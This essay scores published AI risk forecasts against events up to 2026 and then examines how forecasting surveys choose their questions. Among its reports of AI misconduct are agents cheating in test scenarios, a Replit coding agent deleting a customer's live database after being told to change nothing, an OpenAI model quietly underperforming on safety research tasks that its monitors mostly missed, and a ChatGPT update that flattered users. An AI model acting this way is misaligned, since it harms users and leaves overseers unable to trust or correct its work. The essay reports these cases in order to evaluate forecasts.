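*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), written by 26 authors after a workshop in Oxford, describes 19 kinds of attack using AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Some are very specific, such as estimating how much a victim would be willing to pay, or copying a company's model by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. The authors warned that these were not definitive forecasts, and they excluded accidents, mass unemployment and races between AI developers. None of the 19 concerns biology, although one covers unskilled people gaining the abilities of skilled attackers.

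*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021), published about a year before ChatGPT, sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, false information, malicious use, harms from talking with humanlike systems, and economic and environmental damage. Several of these harms were already happening, so listing them took little foresight. The area on humanlike systems was newer. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), which sorts the concerns researchers raise in their papers' ethics statements, credits the taxonomy with introducing it as a category. The taxonomy has no area for systems that misbehave on their own. Slattery and colleagues started from its six areas and added a seventh for failures of AI systems themselves.

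The World Economic Forum asked nearly 1,500 experts to rate 34 risks for its *Global Risks Report 2024*. The experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk over the next two years. That category covers false information from any source, not only from AI. A separate item, adverse outcomes of AI, was outside the top ten over two years but ranked sixth over ten years. This list is the vaguest of the four, but it is the only one that ranks its items, so a grader can check whether the order was right.

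### The record of 2025 and 2026

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, holds over 1,000 entries, according to Grey and Segerie. They include car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of personal data. An entry is good evidence that a kind of harm has happened at least once. The database is a much weaker guide to how important each kind is, because it relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are far more likely to hear about a fake video than about a model that quietly did bad work. Controlled tests and companies' own reports cover some of what the press misses.

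Reward hacking is the clearest correct prediction on any of the lists. The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026). The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Amodei and colleagues had also expected reward hacking to become more common as AI agents and their environments grew more complex. This prediction is less certain, because two of the most capable models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had low rates (Fable cheated in 4.1% of runs). A company's training methods seem to affect the rate at least as much as the model's capability does.

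"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was also right to warn about side effects, although the harm came mostly from coding agents rather than robots. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after being told to change nothing. Safe exploration looks like the least important of the paper's five problems so far, probably because developers can let language models practise where mistakes do little harm.

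In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported a behavior that none of the four lists specifically named. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% when the same kind of work was framed as improving AI's capabilities. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This doesn't clearly count as reward hacking, because completing fewer items lowers the score. Amodei and colleagues deserve some credit for their broad warning that people would struggle to check AI systems' work, but they did not describe a system that puts less effort into tasks it has doubts about.

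*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) came closer to predicting flattery. It warned that designers who can't inspect every result will rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy, and that these don't fully track what people care about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a few days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The 2016 paper had identified this mechanism but not the harm to users.

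Weidinger and colleagues warned that people might rely too much on humanlike systems and that such systems could exploit their trust. Families of several teenagers who died by suicide have since sued chatbot companies. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which at 800 million users would be 1.2 million people. Neither fact shows how often chatbots cause harm, since attachment is not always harmful and lonely or distressed people may be more likely to use chatbots. But companies and courts now treat the issue as serious, so it deserves a yes in the first column.

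The 2018 list did very well on hacking. Brundage and colleagues described both automated hacking and software that estimates what a victim will pay. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to extort at least 17 organisations, including by working out how much ransom to demand. In November 2025, it described a spying campaign against about thirty targets in which Claude did 80–90% of the work. Brundage and colleagues expected such uses too early, since their five-year forecast period ended in February 2023. They also cite a survey of people at a security conference, 62% of whom expected attackers to use AI even sooner, within 12 months.

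The 2018 list's item on copying models was an even better pick because it was so specific. The Next Web (September 2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs on an industrial scale. The mechanism was only partly right, because the forecast was that attackers would infer a model's internal numbers, whereas training on its outputs copies its behaviour.

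| Outcome | 2016 list (accidents) | 2018 list (attacks) | 2021 list (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat on tasks | Named exactly | Out of scope | Not named |
| Unannounced poor work on safety research | Broad level only | Out of scope | Not named |
| Flattery and harm to chatbot users | Mechanism only | Out of scope | Harm named, not flattery |
| AI-assisted hacking | Set aside | Named exactly | Named |
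| Copying of rivals' models | Set aside | Named, method partly right | Not named |
| Fakes in election campaigns | Set aside | Named exactly | Named broadly |

The rows are hand-picked, so the table can't give a recall score, but it does show why scope matters. A government that relied only on the 2016 list would have missed most of the crime, and one that relied only on the 2018 list would have missed every accident. Each group had told readers what it was leaving out, so it is fair to mark those cells "out of scope" or "set aside". Readers are better off using more than one list, though the lists aren't always independent. Slattery and colleagues built on the 2021 taxonomy partly because it was among the most cited, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either list covers the right risks.

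### Election disinformation

The Forum's report noted that nearly three billion people were due to vote over the following two years, and warned that false information could undermine the legitimacy of the governments they elected. Brundage and colleagues had already described realistic fake videos of national leaders and personalised messages to voters in swing districts, while Weidinger and colleagues had warned that language models would make disinformation cheaper. (Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021 went further and had propaganda split the internet.)

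The fakes did appear. In March 2022, just over four years into the five-year period that the 2018 list covered, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to surrender. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But people who studied the 2024 elections found far less than the warnings had suggested.

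Stockwell and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counted 16 pieces of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. They found no evidence that such content had measurably changed any election result, including in the United States, but thought it had inflamed debate and amplified other falsehoods. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed cases compiled by *Wired* and found that half involved no intent to deceive. They judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections.

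These studies counted only what people noticed. Fact-checkers investigate fakes that go viral, but not a message written by a model and sent privately to one voter. Meta's 1% figure may also be low, partly because nobody can reliably recognise text written by AI. Nobody can measure very small effects on votes either. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by less than one percentage point, and no opinion poll could detect whether fakes had shifted the vote by a fifth of a point.

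A second reply is that the harm may be indirect. Once voters know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real one can call it fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in experiments with over 15,000 Americans and found a narrower effect than people feared, since such denials won back some support when the scandal was reported in text but did little when there was video.

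The effects may also be late. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) had voters chat with a model that argued for one candidate. In the United States, Trump supporters who talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. These are large effects for political persuasion. But the participants had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters who disagree with it to talk to its model.

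Prevention might also explain some of the calm. Meta said its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. This is evidence that Meta took a precaution, but it doesn't show how many people meant to deceive, since many of the requests were surely jokes.

The argument becomes easier to settle if a grader splits the warning into separate claims.

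| Claim | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| People will make convincing fakes of politicians | Right |
| AI fakes will make up much of the misinformation in the 2024 elections | Wrong |
| AI fakes will visibly decide a major election in 2024 | Wrong |
| They will shift votes by amounts too small to measure | Untestable with the evidence collected |
| Conversations with AI can change voters' minds | Right in experiments, unproven in campaigns |
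| Misinformation of all kinds will be the world's most severe risk in 2024 and 2025 | Probably wrong |

The last verdict depends on how misinformation is weighed against the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and on how much it contributed to other crises. The Forum's experts ranked misinformation second in January 2026, behind economic conflict between states, but that is another opinion survey and can't settle whether the first survey was right.

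Whether an event counts as a hit depends partly on how broadly the risk was worded. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence files described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. This is close to what the Forum's report warned about, so it counts as a hit for "misinformation and disinformation", but not for a prediction of fake videos made with AI. The case rested mainly on coordinated accounts and undeclared promotion.

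The claim that effects are hidden should be considered, but it can't earn credit indefinitely. A forecaster who makes it should say what would reveal the effects and by when. For example, a platform could withhold suspected AI accounts from a random sample of users before the 2028 American election and compare how the two groups vote. If several such studies found nothing, the claim should be scored as wrong.

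### Did alignment writers name the wrong difficulty?

People disagree about what happened with elections, and they can also disagree about what a forecaster said. The best-documented dispute over a forecaster's words involves the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and three of its writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. MIRI is a Californian group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

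Much of the argument is about a 2007 parable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about whatever its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the owner asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The building explodes and hurls her body out. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

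Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. But he says its writers described two other difficulties. The first was producing a function that anyone could consult and that would rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and the second was making a machine care about following it. Understanding alone doesn't provide the function, because a machine that understands human values might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what users meant. Barnett concludes that the first difficulty was smaller than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI should therefore be somewhat more hopeful.

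As evidence, he quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected superintelligent machines to predict human judgements easily. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because it makes them harder to get into a machine's preferences, and that a machine can know what people want without wanting it too. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, since the bearings might be part of the design but were never the obstacle.

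Soares noted that he had written in his paper's abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also thought Barnett had set the bar for the first difficulty too low, because answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does not identify goals that would still be good if a vastly more powerful system pursued them. Bensinger, who had worked on the talk, said the broom was a toy problem meant to show that nobody could write a formal description of a system that does a simple job without dangerous side effects. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

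In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the parable to say that its example is not about an AI. Some readers found this hard to accept because the genie looks like a stand-in for one. The text supports both sides. The owner's problem is specifying the wish, as Barnett says, but the parable's solution is a genie that shares the owner's values, which is closer to Yudkowsky's account.

MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, also supports both sides. It says that a system able to work out the intended goals is not enough, because someone must also build it to pursue them, which is what MIRI's writers say they meant all along. In the next paragraph, the agenda calls writing out people's intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and suggests that machines could learn them from data instead. Barnett has this difficulty in mind, and learning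 from data is roughly the method that eased it.

The score therefore depends on which claim the grader takes from the old texts.

| What the texts said would be hard | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Getting AI to understand what people want | Wrong, but neither side attributes this claim to MIRI |
| Getting usable judgements of everyday outcomes from AI | Wrong; models give them on request |
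| Getting judgements that stay sound when a superhuman system acts on them | Pending |
| Stopping AI from taking its goals too literally | Mostly wrong for spoken instructions, right for training rewards |
| Getting AI to care about what people want | Right that this is a separate problem; its difficulty is still open |

The fourth row comes from Barnett's own review of his post a year later. He admitted that his language had been careless and restated his main point as one about a belief common around 2015, that an AI would pursue a slightly flawed goal rigidly and to extremes. Chatbots rarely treat a request that way, but an agent that cheats on a test follows the measure instead of the purpose, much as the broom did. This failure comes from the signals used in training, where Amodei and colleagues had expected it, rather than from the user's instructions.

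OpenAI's finding about safety research is relevant to the last row. Astra could do the work OpenAI's staff wanted but did less of it, so a model can be able to do a task and still be unwilling, as Soares's abstract warned. However, OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. That seems more like a machine acting on values it had picked up from people, in a way its makers had not intended, than one indifferent to human values.

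A fair grader would credit MIRI for naming the problem of making machines care, but would still count its partial failure on specification. To decide what a text claimed, the grader could show it to people who know nothing about the dispute and ask each to write down what it predicts will go wrong. If they disagree, the author should lose some credit, because an ambiguous warning gave its first readers less to act on. The author's recollection is useful evidence but should not settle the matter, because hindsight bias affects authors as well as critics who read the old texts after using GPT-4.

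New predictions would help more than further close reading. Barnett asked Soares for something that people can do but models would not be able to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the upcoming models to produce the indirect answers that he and others later reached, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He called this test only loosely related, but somebody could run it.

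### Risks that have not happened

Many of the most serious risks on AI risk lists have not occurred. Each may still happen, it may have been unlikely but worth listing, or the forecaster may have been wrong. To tell which, a grader needs to know when the forecaster expected the event, what it depended on and how likely they thought it was.

An item is pending if its date has not passed or if something it depends on has not happened. A warning about what superhuman AI would do can't be scored for accuracy until superhuman AI exists, so a list made up entirely of such items has no score yet.

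An unlikely risk can be worth listing even if it never happens. A 2% chance of a $10 billion loss justifies spending $20 million to halve it, because the expected saving is $100 million. Even without the spending, there would be no loss 49 times in 50, and someone could then call the warning a false alarm. A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence against a rare danger. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10% a year, another puts it at 1%, and a reader trusts them equally. After three years without a disaster, the reader should still give the first forecaster a 43% chance of being right, and after ten years, a 28% chance.

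Forecasts about frequent events can be tested much sooner. Someone who gave each of five large elections an even chance of being visibly decided by AI fakes should have put the chance of seeing none at only 3%. Grouping rare risks also helps. A forecaster who lists twenty independent dangers at 10% each should expect two to happen, with a 12% chance that none do. AI risks are not independent, since one breakthrough in capability could set off several, so seeing none happen is weaker evidence against the forecaster than these figures suggest.

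A forecaster is wrong if the conditions were met repeatedly and the harm didn't follow, or if a test shows the mechanism doesn't work. If the date has merely passed, only the fourth column is wrong. The scenario in which a robot assassinates a minister is hard to grade. Its five-year period has ended and nothing like it has come to light, but Brundage and colleagues gave no probability and said some of their scenarios might never happen. The grader can only write "not stated" and count the scenario among the items that have not mattered so far.

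Of the important risks, AI help with biological weapons is the hardest to score, because nobody wants to wait for an attack. A grader can instead check an earlier step, whether AI makes unskilled people better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without it, which was not a significant difference.

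This is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent biologists. It's much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The models are also more than a year old. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) treats that later model as having reached Anthropic's lower risk threshold for biology, which concerns weapons that already exist. Safeguards may also have stopped people from trying. The right mark for now is "pending", and a larger trial with easier tasks and late-2026 models could change it.

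## How surveys and tournaments choose their questions

The organiser of a forecasting survey chooses the variables and the grader scores only the answers, so respondents can't add variables of their own, as people who write lists of risks can. As with the 1973 survey of imaginary AI products, the organiser is responsible for the first column of the record and the forecasters are mostly responsible for the last.

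Forecasting platforms, websites where anyone can forecast on hundreds of questions, have the same limit. In 2023, Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, reviewed its record on AI questions, and it too graded the answers, not the choice of questions.

### A survey of AI progress in 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI later helped compare their answers with the results. Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Five questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

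| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

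Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, and the worst was 20 percentage points too low. The starting scores make the forecasters look a little better than they were, because some people were extrapolating from a much higher FrontierMath score. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24%, and the organisers updated their figures several weeks after the survey opened.

The forecasters did worse on the other questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Their median forecasts of the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and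 nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from when predicting AI's effects on the world. If so, a survey made up of benchmark questions will make its participants look more skilful than one about what benchmarks are supposed to indicate.

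The organisers' eleven questions covered coding, hacking and revenue, which all mattered. But they left out other important topics: electricity, chip supply, chatbots that flatter or harm their users, and the Chinese open models that nearly caught up with American ones.

Some questions also depended on what one company chose to measure. The organisers could not settle a question about a fourth rating, for persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, although AI's ability to persuade people had not become less important. The question about weapons depended on OpenAI's own label, and a question about the laboratory trial with 153 novices might have had the opposite answer.

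People who expected machines to overtake humans by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AI to take decades to replace human workers, because the benchmarks may measure little of what workers do. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Another year of benchmark scores would do little to settle his disagreement with people who expect rapid change.

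### Choosing what somebody already measures

Organisers need questions that somebody can settle, and it helps to have past figures to show the forecasters, so they tend to choose indicators that somebody already publishes. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found it very narrow. Of 71 quantitative findings, 62 were benchmark results and only four came from field experiments on what AI does for people at work. A single programme supplied 52 of the 71: METR's work on "time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

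The audit shows what ready-made numbers an organiser will find, but it doesn't prove that forecasters choose indicators because they are measurable. Costa selected many of the systems for a planned analysis of computing power and ability, so the sample leans towards systems with the data needed for that analysis. The audit also doesn't record indicators that forecasters considered and rejected.

Computing power is an example of an important indicator dropping out of public view. Cotra's model and Epoch AI's estimates for 2030 both depended on it. Costa found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open systems had such an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems, all closed, had both figures, so anyone forecasting how much ability a given amount of computing will produce has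 seven data points, none from the newest closed models. A survey organiser might reasonably stop asking about computing power, although it matters as much as ever.

Even an indicator that stays available can change. METR revised its time-horizon test, and for the seven systems scored on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A forecast of a doubling could therefore be right on the old version and too low on the new one.

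An organiser can check whether measurability is driving the choice of questions by collecting candidates first and then having their importance and feasibility rated separately. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used this format in a Delphi survey. Fifteen experts proposed questions for researchers who study AI forecasting, and twelve of them then rated each question from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. The questions were research topics, such as how to make forecasts useful for decisions, rather than events to forecast, but the same format would suit a forecasting survey. The organiser could publish the important items that scored too low on feasibility to be included, so that readers would know what the survey left out and somebody might start measuring it.

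### Interviews that start from the outcome

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried choosing questions by starting with an outcome people care about and working backwards to events that would change people's minds about it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Interviewees then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise their probability of extinction. They picked the best event and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened,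 then did the same for two later dates. The sequence of events and probabilities forms a conditional tree. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact rules. One idea was that AI systems might start shutting people out of ordinary life. The resulting question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or do one of several similar things.

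Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending only about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. They also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold Markets. This let the researchers compare 13 of their own questions with 10 from the platforms.

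### Calculating the value of information

The rating measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Call the final outcome U and the event in the question c. The value of information is

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c) ‖ P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U|not c) ‖ P(U)]

P(U|c) is the forecaster's probability of U if c happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p has moved from an old one q:

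KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Someone who thinks U has a one-in-a-million chance has very little left to learn about it, so all their values will be tiny. To make forecasters comparable, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of finding out for certain whether U will happen. This maximum is the entropy of U:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

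As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks U has a 10% chance. The forecaster gives event A a 20% chance and would raise the probability of U to 30% if it happened. The two possible new probabilities have to average out to the present 10%, so the probability without A must be 5%. With logarithms to base two, the move from 10% to 30% is worth 0.222 bits and the move from 10% to 5% is worth 0.024. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or 0.064 bits. The entropy of U is 0.469 bits, so the question about A captures 13.6% of the maximum. Here it is beside two other questions:

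| Event | Chance it happens | Chance of U if it does | Chance of U if it doesn't | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 13.6% |
| B | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| C | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |

B would be a shock, but the forecaster thinks it is very unlikely. C has about even odds, which would make it attractive for a forecasting tournament, but the answer would change almost nothing.

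### Nine times as informative

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten from the platforms. The superforecasters learned nothing measurable from two of the popular questions, about films made by AI and about language models playing chess.

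The platforms were not trying to maximize this number. McCaslin and colleagues thought that only one of the top five questions on Metaculus in July 2024 was interesting mainly as a sign of something bigger. That question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The interviewees were looking for such signs, and the question writers adjusted thresholds to make the answers more informative.

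A bigger problem is that the interview questions had passed a filter. The researchers chose most of them from a pool of 75 because they had scored well in a first round, which relied partly on the same eight superforecasters. They chose the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, they included two randomly selected questions that had done badly in the first round. These two averaged 0.14% of the maximum, and the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from filtering, which would take far less work than interviews. Researchers could test this by putting all 265 questions in the platform collection through the same filter and comparing the highest-scoring questions from each source.

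One superforecaster also had a large effect on the result. The top question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, scored 3.55% of the maximum on average. This superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which the formula scores at 25% of the maximum. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%. Without the superforecaster's answer, the advantage for 2030 questions would shrink by about a third, but the interview questions would still be well ahead.

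The interviews also produced a different mix of subjects.

| Subject | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment (whether AI does what people intend) | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

Because this comparison doesn't depend on anybody's estimate of the probability of extinction, it is better evidence for issue identification than the ninefold ratio. It shows that platform users had paid relatively little attention to subjects that experts raised often. One of the researchers also compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about alignment with the platform's questions and found that only two were already fully or mostly covered. The platform had especially few questions about AI systems seeking power and about what AI developers think of the risks. This was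 the judgement of one person, who had helped to run the interviews.

### Informative to whom?

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated the short list, though only four to six of them answered each question. On average they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The two groups' ratings of the questions were also very different.

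| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting or travel | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, specialists think germs that could end humanity will soon be feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
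| By 2070, there is still no general AI that is also aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters tended to want evidence of actual harm, while the experts cared more about how capable AI becomes and whether anyone manages to align it. If there were no aligned general AI by 2070, the experts would become more worried. The superforecasters would on average become less worried, perhaps because they would take this to mean that nobody had built general AI at all.

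With so few people, random variation could explain much of this pattern. It is also impossible to tell whether the groups differ because of their training or because one was already worried and the other wasn't. But the scores show that a question's value of information depends on whose beliefs it would change, so an organiser who reports that value should say whose beliefs it refers to.

The experts also expected to learn much more from the questions for 2050 and 2070, which averaged 5.9% of the maximum, than from those for 2030, which averaged 0.63%. The low figure for 2030 is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the argument soon, but it may be partly due to a bad short list, since the colleagues who stood in for the experts in the first round had misjudged which 2030 questions the experts would find useful.

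### Expected learning and real importance

Value of information measures what forecasters think would change their minds. If they are wrong about what causes what, they will give high scores to irrelevant events. The score also depends on the outcome the organiser starts from. A question about the electricity grid would probably score close to zero if the outcome is human extinction and much higher if it is the size of the largest AI model in 2030.

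Forecasts can change between surveys for reasons other than the answers to the questions. In July 2023 the superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%. When seven of them answered a further survey in early 2024, the average was 0.94%, nearly four times as high, because one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. The questions' first deadline was still six years away, so their answers had not caused the increase. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been recent events or the effort of thinking through combinations of scenarios.

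McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to the participants from 2030 onwards to see whether their views changed as they had predicted. This would test whether people know what would persuade them. A grader would still need a reference list of what mattered to test whether the questions picked the right issues. The researchers also suggest trying the method on subjects where the answers come sooner. A two-year outcome in AI, such as how much computing the largest companies install, would suit both tests.

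The effort required also limits this method. The researchers held two dozen interviews and wrote 75 questions, and the experts were less willing to rate questions than to suggest them.

### Predicting what other judges will say

An organiser has to choose questions years before anyone knows which of them mattered. In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to judge them immediately. The organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median judgement and earns more the closer they get. The scores are ready within days, even if the subject is a disaster in 2070, and the teams can judge anything, including which questions are worth asking.

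To choose questions, each team builds a conditional tree, and a panel of superforecasters estimates the probabilities along its branches. If X is the disaster and A an earlier event, the organiser calculates

Evidence ratio = |mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average of the two standard deviations)

The standard deviations measure how much the panel disagrees about X in each case, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the panel's average for X is 20% with A and 8% without it, and the standard deviations are 5 and 3 points, the ratio is 12/4, or 3. Whether the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series, the proposal's example of a useless question, would score about zero. Another team then tries to predict the tree, so that the first team will look for branches it missed or doesn't need.

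Unlike value of information, this ratio doesn't include the probability of A, so an extremely improbable event can get an excellent score. Karger and colleagues know this and advise teams to look for events between two extremes. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the long-run danger but is extremely unlikely, while naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely raise it. A formula that includes the probability would be safer.

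They use game theory to argue that the method rewards honest forecasts. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any work, all copy 100 million from a quick web search, or all do careful modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if they all believe that at least one of them will do the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, each of them has to do it to win.

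A more general model in the proposal covers forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize. If α is the weight they give to the truth and π the weight of the prize, their best answer is

f = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who has no reason to think the others see things differently will expect the others' average to equal their own best estimate. The two terms are then the same, so it is best for the forecaster to give their honest estimate.

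The same formula shows why the method may reward consensus. Suppose a forecaster notices something others have missed and puts a risk at 30%, but expects the others to say 10%. If the prize matters three times as much to the forecaster as the truth, the best answer is (30 + 3 × 10)/4, or 15%. A larger prize would push the answer closer to 10%. Similarly, a forecaster who realised in 2024 that household electricity bills would turn voters against data centres would have had good reason to leave this out if they expected others to miss it.

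Karger and colleagues answer that teams can be large enough to leave little private knowledge. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But each person might have only a 1% chance of thinking of a truly unusual idea, and then the chance that all 50 miss it is 61%. Karger and colleagues' other precautions, such as keeping team members anonymous and recruiting people with reputations to protect, help prevent cheating and laziness, but they don't help the team think of unusual ideas.

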